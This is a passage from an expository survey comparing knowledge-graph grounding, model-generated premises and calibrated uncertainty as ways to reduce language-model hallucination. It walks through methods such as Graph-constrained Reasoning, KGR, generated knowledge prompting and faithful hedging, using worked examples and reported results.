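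Chaudhri and colleagues also concede a good deal to the other side. In 1995 Lenat asked how far anyone would get without everyday common sense like Cyc's, and predicted that experience would settle the question. They say that it remains open, but that researchers have made great progress on many of the tasks Lenat had in mind, such as translation and speech understanding, using neural networks and knowledge graphs. They add that programs without explicit common sense now do well on the Winograd schema challenge, which was supposed to require it. The challenge tests whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The case for curated knowledge therefore depends more on people's inability to check what models know than on limits in what models can do. The statement also offers no results, because it is a plan for a resource that had yet to be built.

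### Why a triple might be a better premise

In *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father, and it gave 17 June 1771. Wikidata contained the triple (Nicolas Chopin, date of birth, 15 April 1771). Either date could be wrong, so the argument for the triple is based on what people can do with it.

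A triple makes one claim in a fixed format, so a person can read it at a glance and a program can compare it with other claims. If it has a reference, as many Wikidata statements do, a reader can follow it and judge the source. Chopin has the identifier Q1268 in Wikidata, which distinguishes him from anyone else with the same name. An answer can therefore cite a particular premise that someone else can find later.

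A triple is also easier to correct than a fact stored in a language model. If a date in the graph is wrong, an editor can change it once, and every program that consults the current graph will get the new date. Programs that use an old copy will need an update. A user who corrects a chatbot changes the text of one conversation but not the model's parameters.

A generated sentence has none of this by itself. A reader can check it, but has to find a source from scratch. Asking the model for a source may not help, because it can fabricate one. Lenat and Marcus describe a physician who questioned an unexpected answer from ChatGPT and received a reference to a journal article. The journal was real and the named authors had published in it, but the article did not exist.

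Knowing a fact's source helps most when the fact is about a specific entity. The volunteer who added (car, UsedFor, driving) probably knows no more about cars than the reader does, so for common sense, a curated graph is valuable mostly because people check its entries and share corrections. Its value therefore depends on how carefully they do both.

### From a question to an answer with triples

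Most systems that use a graph follow roughly the same procedure. Suppose the question is "When was Frédéric Chopin's father born?"

1. **Find the concepts.** A program, often a language model, picks out "Frédéric Chopin", "father" and "born".
2. **Match them to the graph.** "Frédéric Chopin" matches the node Q1268. "Father" and "born" match relations.
3. **Collect nearby triples.** The links from Chopin's node lead to his father, his mother and many other things. The father's birthday is one link further on, so the program has to search two links deep. If every node had 50 links, this would produce about 2,500 triples.
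4. **Rank them by relevance.** The program scores each triple or path against the question, or asks a language model to choose. The useful path here is Frédéric Chopin → father → Nicolas Chopin → date of birth → 15 April 1771.
5. **Turn them into sentences.** The path becomes "Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin. Nicolas Chopin was born on 15 April 1771."
6. **Pass them to the model.** The model receives the sentences together with the question and writes an answer. Alansari and Luqman note that a system can first check whether the paths it has found support an answer well enough.
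7. **Return the triples with the answer.** The user sees the date and the two triples behind it.

The early steps, picking entities and ranking triples, are hard. Guan and colleagues found that a language model was better overall than two standard programs at picking out the right entities from a set of complex questions, but only 45% of the entities it picked were useful, and it found 60% of the useful ones. Common words such as "films" and "apple" brought in many irrelevant triples. In the ranking step, when they retrieved more triples, the model selected more of the important ones but also many more irrelevant ones. They used models from 2023, and newer ones may do better.

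A program can tell which links to follow almost entirely from the wording of the question about Chopin, but often it can't do this with a commonsense question. For example, it can look up the concepts in "Has the grinning woman been shot?", but no word in the question corresponds to a relation such as "injury causes pain", so it has to search much more widely.

One way to narrow the search is to start from possible answers as well as from the question. Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026) did this with factual questions and Wikidata in *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*. They observed that when a model's first answer is wrong, the right one often appears among its next 10 to 40 attempts. Their system has the model write many different answers, then finds the shortest paths in Wikidata linking each answer to the things named in the question. A separate ranking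 program scores the answers using features such as the paths' length and a description of the paths in words.

For the question "Who was Chopin's father?", Nicolas Chopin is one link away from the composer, but so is Chopin's mother, so the ranking program has to consider the label on the link as well as the distance. Salnikov and colleagues report that their method consistently improved the ranking of answers. They also built a public website that draws the paths and describes them in plain language. The method uses the graph to choose among the model's own suggestions, so it can't produce the right answer if the model never suggests it.

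### Allowing only paths that exist

In the basic procedure, the model can ignore or misquote the sentences it receives. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) prevents misquotation by controlling each word, or piece of a word, the model writes. The system first collects every path of up to two links that starts from something named in the question. It writes each path as a line of text and stores the lines in a prefix tree, which shows the possible continuations of any given beginning.

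The model then writes a path one piece at a time. At each point, the system multiplies the model's probability for the next piece by a constraint C:

C = 1 if some stored path begins with the text so far plus that piece, and C = 0 otherwise.

Any continuation that would leave the graph therefore has a probability of zero. After "Frédéric Chopin → father →", for example, the only possible continuation would be the name the graph gives. Once the path is complete, the model writes a possible answer without this constraint. A small, specially trained model produces ten paths, each with a possible answer, and a larger general model reads them all and gives the final answer.

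In one published example, the small model had to name the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson. Without the constraint, it invented a child and another parent for that child, and named the wrong woman. With the constraint, it went from Ferguson to one of his children, then to that child's other parent, and correctly answered Ayaan Hirsi Ali.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions about Freebase, an older graph of entity facts. They counted a question as a success if any correct answer appeared in the output. With the graph, ChatGPT's success rate rose from 59.3% to 92.6% on the simpler set and from 34.7% to 72.7% on the more complex one. A fairer baseline is ChatGPT answering several times and keeping the most consistent answers, which gave 83.5% and 56.0% without the graph. The remaining gains are substantial, but the questions suit the method because both sets are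 based on Freebase.

They also tested models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday questions, with ConceptNet as the graph. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 79% to 85%, and the newer GPT-4o-mini's rose from 91% to 94%. All these models are now old. GPT-4o-mini started higher and gained less, which may mean that a commonsense graph adds less as models improve, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

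The most informative result is that removing the constraint hardly changed the success rate on the complex set but cut the share of correct answers whose path was in the graph from 100% to 48.1%. So on those questions, the constraint greatly improved the reasons given but had little effect on accuracy. This supports the argument about checking better than the argument that graphs make models more accurate, which needs independent tests.

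### Correcting a draft

Guan and colleagues take the opposite approach with KGR (Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting), in which the model answers first and the graph is used afterwards. They point out that a model may rely on facts about people or things that the question never mentions, such as Nicolas Chopin in the question about the composer's father. A search based only on the question can miss those facts, but the model's draft will usually name the people and things involved.

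In the Chopin example, the draft claims that Frédéric's father was Nicolas and that Nicolas was born on 17 June 1771. The model separates the two claims and identifies the entities in them. The program retrieves triples about those entities from Wikidata, and the model selects the relevant ones. The model then compares each claim with the triples, finds that the date should be 15 April, and rewrites the draft. The cycle can run again on the new version.

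A second round of corrections is sometimes necessary. In one example, ChatGPT had to name the region whose capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died. Its draft said he died in Moscow and gave the Central Federal District, the Russian region around Moscow, as the answer. The first round changed the place of death to Rome but didn't change the region, so the draft now said that Rome was the capital of the Central Federal District. The second round changed the region to Lazio, which is correct.

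Guan and colleagues tested KGR on 50 questions from each of three collections. The table gives the share of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched the expected answer.

| Method | Simple Questions | Mintaka (complex questions) | HotpotQA (several facts needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 22.0% | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, no graph | 10.0% | 53.1% | 24.5% |
| Triples found from the question | 54.0% | 48.0% | 28.0% |
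| KGR | 58.0% | 53.1% | 32.7% |

With 50 questions, each answer counts for two percentage points, so several of these differences amount to only two or three questions. The gain on Simple Questions is large, but looking up triples from the question achieved most of it. On Mintaka, KGR only matched step-by-step reasoning without a graph. A rival method that corrected answers with web searches reached 30.6% on HotpotQA, about one question behind KGR. These early results with 2023 models show that correcting a draft can work, but not how much better it is than the alternatives.

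KGR can also leave errors in place. The same kind of model writes the draft, chooses the evidence and judges whether the two agree, and most of the failures came from picking the wrong entities or triples. If the graph has nothing on a claim, the model relies on what it learned in training. A corrected answer may therefore mix claims the graph supports with unchecked ones, and a user needs to see which are which.

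### Stating the rule openly

Many everyday questions require both facts about entities and common sense. *Right for Right Reasons* (Toroghi et al., 2024) gives the example of a traveller who asks whether they need separate visas to see the Venus of Willendorf, a prehistoric figurine, and to attend that summer's Olympics. A graph is unlikely to contain the answer as a single triple, but it may contain the facts that lead to it. The paper's method, R3, has the language model write down the general rule it is using, then ties each factual step to a triple in the graph.

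For the traveller, the rule might be that one short-stay visa covers two countries if both belong to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without routine checks at their shared borders. The facts are that the figurine is in Vienna, the Games are in Paris, and Austria and France both belong to the area. A reader can look up each fact and judge the rule separately. If the rule stayed hidden in the model's parameters, the reader would see only a "no" and could not tell whether it came from a sound rule or a lucky guess.

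Toroghi and colleagues tested R3 on answering questions, checking claims and matching recommendations to people's preferences. They report that it outperformed earlier methods and reduced hallucinations and reasoning errors. They focused particularly on long-tail entities, on which models hallucinated more. These results also date from 2024 and the models of that time.

R3 sensibly takes entity facts from the graph and has the model supply a rule that fits the case. But the model generates that rule, so it could tie every factual step to a true triple and still reach a false conclusion from an invented rule. R3 makes such a rule easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

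### What a cited triple guarantees

A system can guarantee that every triple it cites, including each step of a longer path, is in the graph. Graph-constrained Reasoning does this by generating only paths that exist in the graph. Any other system can do it by looking up each triple and removing those it can't find before showing the answer to the user.

Luo and colleagues call this result "zero hallucination", but they define the term to mean that a path is fully in the graph. A triple can be in a graph and still be false. Two contradictory triples in Wikidata could both pass the test. How often a cited triple is false depends on the quality of the graph.

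A true triple may also be irrelevant. When Luo and colleagues used a small model without special training to write the paths, the success rate was only 28%, even though the constraint still applied. ChatGPT had done about twice as well without a graph. The untrained model probably chose real paths that had little to do with the questions, which seem to have misled the larger model that read them.

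Even true and relevant triples don't guarantee that the conclusion follows. Luo and colleagues illustrate a path with Alice, who is married to Bob, who is the father of Charlie. They suggest that Alice could be Charlie's mother, but she could also be his stepmother. Similarly, the answer in the Ferguson example was right, but the triples shown did not prove it, since two people can have a child together without being married.

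Finally, the model may not have used the triples it cites. In another example from Luo and colleagues, a model working without the constraint wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he came from Mobile, Alabama, so the answer clearly didn't come from the stated path. With the constraint, the path and the answer both gave Mobile, but that agreement doesn't show that the model got the answer from the path.

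Research on commonsense systems has found the same problem. Many of these systems process the question and the graph separately and combine the results at the end. *Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanations in Commonsense Question Answering* (Aglionby and Teufel) argues that in such systems, an explanation taken from the graph leaves out any reasoning the language model did while processing the question. *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering* (Zhai, Zubiaga and colleagues) finds that the graph component's output can differ from the model's prediction. A simple check is to replace a cited triple with a false one and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that triple.

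## The case for letting the language model supply the knowledge

In the visa example, the graph supplied the facts about Vienna and Paris, but the language model had to generate the rule that connected them. Supporters of generated knowledge see this as typical, because most everyday questions depend on a premise that nobody has entered in a graph, and a model can generate one to fit the question.

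Part of the problem is the number of possible combinations. A question could bring together any two of 10,000 everyday concepts, which makes about 50 million pairs, and "grin" and "shot" are only one of them. General rules like Cyc's cover many pairs at once, but a program then has to find the right rules and combine them. A language model can do both in one sentence, such as "gunshot victims rarely grin."

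Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, add that a graph helps most when it matches the questions. CommonsenseQA's questions were derived from ConceptNet, so ConceptNet has useful entries for them, which makes the gains that Luo and colleagues measured on CommonsenseQA less surprising. Such gains tend to shrink when questions come from elsewhere, and for some tests no suitable graph exists.

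The lack of a reference also matters little if somebody reads the generated rule, because most adults can judge an everyday rule without one.

### How generated knowledge prompting works

Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write statements that a second model used to answer questions. GPT-3's prompt contained an instruction, five examples and the new question. Each example paired a question with a statement that helps to answer it without stating the answer. For "penguins have [blank] wings", the statement was "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." They wanted GPT-3 to supply the premises and the second model to draw the conclusion.

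For each question q, the method samples up to M statements k₁, …, k_M from GPT-3, usually with M = 20. It puts each one in front of the question, which gives M new versions, q₁ to q_M. The original question, without a statement, is q₀. The second model then computes a probability for every answer option a under every version, and the method chooses

answer = the option a with the largest value of max p(a | q_m), taken over m = 0, …, M.

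In other words, each option gets the highest probability that any single version gives it, and the option with the highest such score wins.

One of the published examples is "clams have evolved to have [blank] shells", where the options are the numbers from zero to ten and the word "no". Without a statement, the second model gave its highest probability, 0.37, to "no" and only 0.18 to "two". GPT-3 generated the statement "Clams have a bivalve shell", and adding it before the question raised the probability of "two" to 0.89. No other option scored as high in any version of the prompt, so the method answered "two", and a reader can trace that answer to the statement about bivalve shells.

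The rule favors statements that make the model confident, whether or not they are true. If one of the 20 statements had said that clams are soft animals without shells, and this had raised the probability of "no" to 0.95, the answer would have been "no" even if the other 19 had supported "two". Liu and colleagues also tried adding or multiplying the probabilities across versions, which lets the other statements count. On a set of school science questions, these alternatives scored about two points lower than using only the most decisive statement.

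A statement can also help by accident. For "an easel can have [blank] or four legs", the model was almost evenly split between "two" and "three". GPT-3 generated the statement that a tripod is a kind of easel. This is roughly backwards, since a tripod is any three-legged stand, but it led the model to the right answer, "three".

### Results from 2021

The table compares the method with retrieval, in which a program looks up existing text. The first two rows come from the final test questions and the other two from development questions. In the last three rows, the answering model had already been fine-tuned for the task.

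| Test | No statements | Generated statements | Retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense (everyday numbers) | 64.1% | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (true or false) | 70.2% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| QASC (school science) | 81.8% | 84.0% | 90.1% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday situations) | 85.2% | 85.3% | not tested |

The differences between the rows depend largely on what text was available to retrieve. For NumerSense, the retrieved sentences came from Wikipedia and a general collection of statements, and they added only about one point. For CommonsenseQA 2.0, the retrieved text was snippets from Google searches, which did about as well as GPT-3's statements. For QASC, it was the facts that the question writers had used, which did much better than generated statements. So generated statements were more useful than loosely related text but less useful than text made for the purpose, which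 a real system rarely has.

On CommonsenseQA, the fine-tuned model gained almost nothing from relevant statements. It reached 85.4% with random sentences that GPT-3 generated without being given the question, so the small gain from relevant statements is not evidence that their content helped. A version without this fine-tuning rose from 39.9% to 47.3% with statements. Statements seem to help most when a model has not already learned the task.

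The models in these tests are now very old, so the sizes of the gains are weak evidence about current systems. A more lasting result is that GPT-3 improved by nine points on NumerSense when it used its own statements. It evidently contained useful knowledge that it did not use when it answered directly.

### How much a false premise matters

Liu and colleagues had two specialists rate some of the statements without telling them how each one had affected the answer. They judged 83% factually correct, 72% helpful and 13% harmful. Of the statements they called harmful that had also turned a right answer into a wrong one, 86% were false.

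These figures don't show how often GPT-3 wrote false statements. Liu and colleagues sampled at most 50 statements from each of two tests, and included only those that had decided the answer and changed it from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Rejected statements were slightly less accurate. The 86% is also based on at most 13 statements, which is 13% of the sample. It does fit the explanation that false premises mislead models.

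Other evidence suggests that models tolerate small errors. In *Beyond Factuality*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) gave models 500 factual questions, each with a background passage either taken from Wikipedia by a retrieval program or written by a language model.

| Source of the passage | Consistent with evidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, by retrieval | 97.8% | 36.9% |
| LLaMA | 94.2% | 42.0% |
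| ChatGPT | 83.6% | 43.4% |
| FLAN-T5 | 58.4% | 32.5% |

ChatGPT's passages were less reliable than Wikipedia's but led to more right answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to relevance. One question asked for the name of rain, sleet or snow with a high concentration of acids. The retrieval program fetched an accurate passage about ice pellets, and the system answered "icy rain". A passage that LLaMA wrote about the song "The Glory of Love" got minor details wrong but named the right songwriter, which was all the question required. FLAN-T5's passage named the wrong songwriter, so the answer was wrong.

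LLaMA's passages scored slightly lower on relevance than the retrieved ones but still produced more right answers, so relevance can't be the whole explanation. The retrieval program was an early one, and better search would narrow the gap. LLaMA was less reliable on rarely viewed topics, as the theory of one-off facts predicts, so the result shouldn't be extended to obscure subjects.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer routinely supply their own premises. In the more recent *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash simple factual questions, such as the name of the tenth king of Nepal. The model gave a wrong name with reasoning switched off, but when reasoning was on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. They then removed the answer from the list and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning off,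 and it still named the right king. Across two sets of questions, facts the model had recalled helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

However, some of the benefit of reasoning did not depend on facts. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions. The model seems to use the extra text to do more computation. A test of generated premises should therefore compare them with both filler and no premises.

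Gekhman and colleagues also checked the recalled facts with web searches. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the recalled facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Because hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. The gap shrank but didn't disappear. These were facts about specific entities, and nobody has shown that false everyday rules reduce accuracy as much.

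A premise that a language model writes for a particular question may not fit it, either. *MMCOMET* (Kim, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) tested added knowledge on questions about pictures. Plain-text entries from a newer version of ATOMIC lowered the accuracy of two models by one to three points, apparently because the entries matched the words of the question but not the scene. This supports the complaint that general entries are often irrelevant. But the paper also reports that entries paired with images were more reliable than knowledge written by a language model, especially for questions that required reasoning.

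### A graph written by a model

A language model can also write a whole graph in advance. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) compared such a graph with one written by people. In ordinary distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large model's output. Here, the large model first wrote out its knowledge as triples, which people could read and judge.

West and colleagues started from ATOMIC 2020, a larger successor to ATOMIC that was also written by people. They took 100 of its events, such as "X looks at flowers", and showed GPT-3 ten at a time as examples until it had written 165,000 new ones. For each new event, GPT-3 then wrote ten completions for each of seven relations, such as what X needed beforehand, how X feels afterwards and what could prevent the event. Removing duplicates left 6.5 million triples. They estimate the cost at about $6,000,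 versus $40,000 for the 600,000 comparable triples in ATOMIC 2020.

Many of the triples were poor. In one, X was wearing a shirt because he could not find his shirt. In another, a person had a fire in the bath. To remove such triples, West and colleagues had people label 10,000 triples as acceptable or not, and trained a small model, the critic, on most of these labels. They then used the critic to score the whole graph and discarded every triple below a chosen score. To measure the results, they had three paid online workers judge each triple in a random sample.

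| Graph | Triples | Share that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020, written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| GPT-3, light filtering | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| GPT-3, strictest filtering | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

On these seven relations, GPT-3's graph without the critic was about eight points less accurate than the human-curated one. With light filtering it was slightly more accurate, and with strict filtering it was almost ten points more accurate and still four times as large. People had looked at fewer than one in 600 of the triples in the unfiltered graph.

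Judging by the raters' acceptance rates, the critic removed more than half of the good triples at its strictest setting, leaving 2.4 million of about 5.1 million. But the share of triples with clearly different wording rose from 68% to 80%, so the critic didn't simply keep the dullest entries.

The comparison has some limits. The critic learned from the same kind of judgement that West and colleagues used to measure success, so it may have partly learned what online workers find plausible. GPT-3 also depended on people's work, because its examples came from the human graph. All seven relations concern the causes and effects of events, so West and colleagues didn't test physical knowledge, such as what objects are made of, or knowledge about time.

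Like ConceptNet, this kind of graph is a fixed collection that people can inspect and correct, but it has the same problem with questions its makers didn't foresee. West and colleagues partly addressed this by training a small model on the strictly filtered graph to complete triples for new events. Raters accepted 87.5% of its completions, compared with 81.5% for a similar model trained on the human graph and 73.3% for GPT-3 itself.

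Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, applied the idea to customs in five countries, using OpenAI's GPT-4o without a critic. Native speakers judged between 81% and 97% of the English triples correct, depending on the country. GPT-4o also wrote triples in the local language for four of the countries, and 71% to 85% of those were judged correct. Longer chains of events were less reliable. For Japan, 88% of the English triples were correct, but only 43% of the chains made from them were coherent.

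Tonga and colleagues then gave the triples or chains to 12 small models as background for multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy rose by about one point on questions about Indonesia. On questions about Arab countries, the average change ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.4. A mostly correct graph can therefore do little to improve answers.

### A test with premises written to order

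*Commonsense on Demand* tests this view's central claim, that a model can write the right premise for each case. Jayaweera and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b write premises for 2,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, the collection that includes the grinning woman example. The models did the same for 2,000 pairs from ANLI, a collection with longer passages that people wrote to fool models.

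A third model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated every premise from 1 to 10, and a rating of 9 or 10 counted as a pass. On SNLI, 44% of Llama's premises and 64% of gpt-oss-120b's passed. On ANLI, 38% and 57% passed. The table shows label accuracy when the models were given no written premise, when they were given every premise, and when they used only highly rated ones and otherwise kept their direct answer.

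| Model and test | No premise | Every premise | Highly rated premises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, SNLI | 69.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SNLI | 76.8% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ANLI | 63.3% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, ANLI | 68.6% | 66.8% | 73.5% |

Adding every premise helped in two cases and hurt in two. The results for each label suggest that this is because a written premise pushes a model towards a definite answer. On SNLI, Llama's accuracy on contradictions, such as the grinning woman, rose from 53% to 66%. But its accuracy fell from 57% to 32% when the right answer was that the first sentence left the matter open, as with the woman who may or may not be the girl's mother. The other model showed the same pattern.

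Jayaweera and colleagues conclude that generated premises work if they are factual enough, and the last column looks like a clear success. But the judge was given the correct label and told to rate how helpful each premise was, not whether it was true. It might pass a false premise that leads to the right label, such as "people with gunshot wounds never smile", and it would fail a true but useless one, such as "some women wear headscarves". So the 44% pass rate doesn't mean that 56% of Llama's premises were false.

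Showing the judge the correct label also inflates the accuracy figures. Suppose a model labels 70 of 100 pairs correctly without help, and each premise pushes it towards one of the three labels at random. A judge who knows the correct label approves only the premises that point to it. About 10 of the 30 wrong answers will get such a premise and become right. None of the 70 right answers will change, because the system ignores the premises the judge rejects. Accuracy rises to about 80%, although the premises contain no knowledge.

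The real premises were surely better than random, but the experiment can't show how much of the 4- to 8.5-point gain came from the judge's knowledge of the label. Jayaweera and colleagues describe the filter as a stand-in for an oracle and acknowledge that such ratings are usually unavailable in practice. The last column is therefore closer to an upper bound on what filtering could achieve than to the performance of a usable method. The fair comparison is between the first two columns, which show no consistent benefit.

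### Filters that don't know the answer

A usable filter has to judge premises without seeing the correct answer. *Vera* (2023) presents one for common sense, a model that reads a single statement and scores its plausibility between 0 and 1. The model was trained on about six million true and false statements derived from two commonsense knowledge bases, and another 400,000 derived from sets of questions.

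In a test of generated knowledge prompting, an older question-answering model got 60.5% of commonsense questions right without help and 67.4% with GPT-3's statements. Removing every statement that Vera scored at 0.5 or less raised the figure to 70.7%. This filtering increased the benefit of the statements by almost half without using the correct answers. The result is better evidence for selective use than the last column of the previous table, although the models are older.

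Vera also did far better than West and colleagues' critic on general commonsense questions, which suggests that a filter trained on one kind of entry doesn't transfer well to others. In a small test on 27 mistakes that people had found in ChatGPT's answers, Vera flagged 74%. It failed to flag the claim that a lunar eclipse can follow a solar eclipse by one day, which it scored at 0.86.

Vera evaluates each statement by itself, so it can't check whether the statement fits the case. It would probably not reject the premise about mothers that misled the model in the example of the woman and the girl. The filter was also trained mostly on knowledge bases, which weakens the claim that models can do without curated knowledge.

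A filter can check entity facts against outside sources. Gekhman and colleagues simulated a system that makes several attempts at a question and keeps only those in which a web search confirms every recalled fact. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on one set of questions and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other. Most of the gain came from keeping only attempts that recalled facts, whether true or false. Requiring the facts to be true added just over one point on each set and meant running a search for every fact.

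## The case for models that say how sure they are

A filter either keeps a statement or throws it away. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model can also keep a doubtful statement and say that it is doubtful. In their view, people lose trust in a model because of its confident errors, meaning false information given without qualification. They compare a good model to a good doctor. Patients don't expect a doctor to know everything, but they expect to hear whether a diagnosis is certain or only a hypothesis.

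They therefore propose to define a hallucination as a confident error. Suppose one model answers that Chopin's father was born on 17 June 1771, and another gives the same date but marks it as uncertain. Wikidata gives 15 April, so both answers are hallucinations under the usual definition, but only the first is under the narrower one.

Yona and colleagues focus mainly on short factual questions about long-tail entities, which a model answers from memory. They think developers have made models more accurate mostly by getting more facts into them, and have made much less progress on getting models to recognise which facts they lack. They call the missing ability metacognition, which means being aware of one's own uncertainty and acting on it.

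### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, reports 60% confidence in each answer, and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy, but a user can't tell which 60 answers to accept. Yona and colleagues use this example to distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones.

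A model's confidence scores can also be too high and still separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model assigned 90% confidence to each of the 60 right answers and 80% to each of the 40 wrong ones, it would be badly overconfident, but anyone who noticed the pattern could reject every wrong answer.

A common measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect discrimination gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. The model that always gives 60% confidence also gets 0.5, because every comparison is a tie.

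Researchers often measure calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right, weighted by group size. A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence has an error of zero. A model with the same accuracy that assigns 90% to its right answers and 80% to its wrong ones has an error of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, although its AUROC is a perfect 1.

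Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, provide a real case of good calibration with weak discrimination. They trained a small model to answer a question and then state its confidence q, a number between 0 and 1. The reward for each answer was

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64. If the answer's chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore does best by picking the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at the same formula by averaging a threshold-based reward, similar to the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues, over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

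Damani and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers. On questions that required combining several facts, the new reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model's confidence was then almost exactly right on average, but AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.69, which means the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only about seven times in ten. Across six other question sets, including CommonsenseQA, the average calibration error was 0.21 and the average AUROC was 0.68.

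### What it costs to stay silent

If every error counts as a hallucination, a model can avoid hallucinating only by declining to answer whenever it might be wrong, so it will also withhold many right answers. Yona and colleagues call this loss a "utility tax" and use a simulation to estimate its size.

They generated confidence scores for 25,000 imaginary answers, a quarter of them wrong. The right answers tended to score higher, but the two groups overlapped, which gave an AUROC of 0.71. They also adjusted the scores to make calibration almost perfect, so that any loss would come only from how poorly the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. They then had the model decline questions below a confidence cut-off, which they raised until only 5% of all questions received a wrong answer. This discarded 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was about 28%. The table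 shows these results for 100 questions.

| Policy | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Decline when unsure, AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| Decline when unsure, AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 |

Even after these losses, 5 of the 41 answers (about 12%) given at an AUROC of 0.71 are wrong. The loss of right answers falls below 5% only when AUROC reaches about 0.95. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC for factual questions was usually between 0.70 and 0.85. They also plotted the results of leading models on a test of obscure facts, and none combined high accuracy with few errors. Most models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while the more cautious ones gave fewer right answers.

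Many of those AUROC figures come from older models such as GPT-4, and newer models may lose fewer right answers by being cautious. In Artificial Analysis' October results, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly. We don't know how many it would have got right if it had answered every question, but the most accurate model in the earlier comparison got 68%. If Carbon could have matched that, its caution lost it about 15% of the right answers it could have given. This is a rough estimate, but it is well below the losses in the simulation.

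### Faithful uncertainty

Yona and colleagues would rather have the model give answers it is unsure of and express the right amount of doubt about each, which they call faithful uncertainty. An answer is faithful if the confidence its wording conveys matches the model's own confidence, which researchers estimate by asking it the same question many times.

Suppose a model gives 17 June as the birthday of Chopin's father in six out of ten attempts, and other dates in the remaining four. Its confidence in 17 June is then 0.6. In general, for an answer A and k repeated attempts,

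confidence(A) = 1 − (number of attempts that contradict A)/k

The wording gets a score too, called decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give the claim on the strength of the wording alone. For a reply with several claims,

faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims

"He was born on 17 June" has a decisiveness of about 1, so its faithfulness is about 0.6. "He was probably born on 17 June" might have a decisiveness of 0.65, which would give a faithfulness of 0.95. Neither calculation uses his true date of birth.

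Yona and colleagues think models can achieve faithful uncertainty even if they can't detect truth perfectly. To detect its own errors, a model would need some internal sign of whether each claim matches the world, and such a sign may not exist. Faithful hedging only requires the model to express a confidence that its own parameters determine, and anyone can check the result by asking the model again.

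How much a reader gains still depends on how well the model's agreement with itself tracks the truth. A model that was 60% confident in every answer could faithfully report that each time and be no more useful than the one in the earlier example. Faithful hedging therefore doesn't fix weak discrimination. It gives readers the doubtful answers that a cautious model would have withheld and leaves them to do the checking, which works for a birthday they can look up but less well for a claim they can't verify.

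Uncertainty about a premise also has to carry over to the conclusion. A model that correctly hedged each of the six rules in the Cyc example but stated the conclusion without hedging would still be overconfident, because the doubts add up.

### How well models hedge

Models hedge badly by default. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open models and had people look for phrases such as "I think" or "might" in the answers. They asked each question in full and again with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise mostly answered as if the question were complete.

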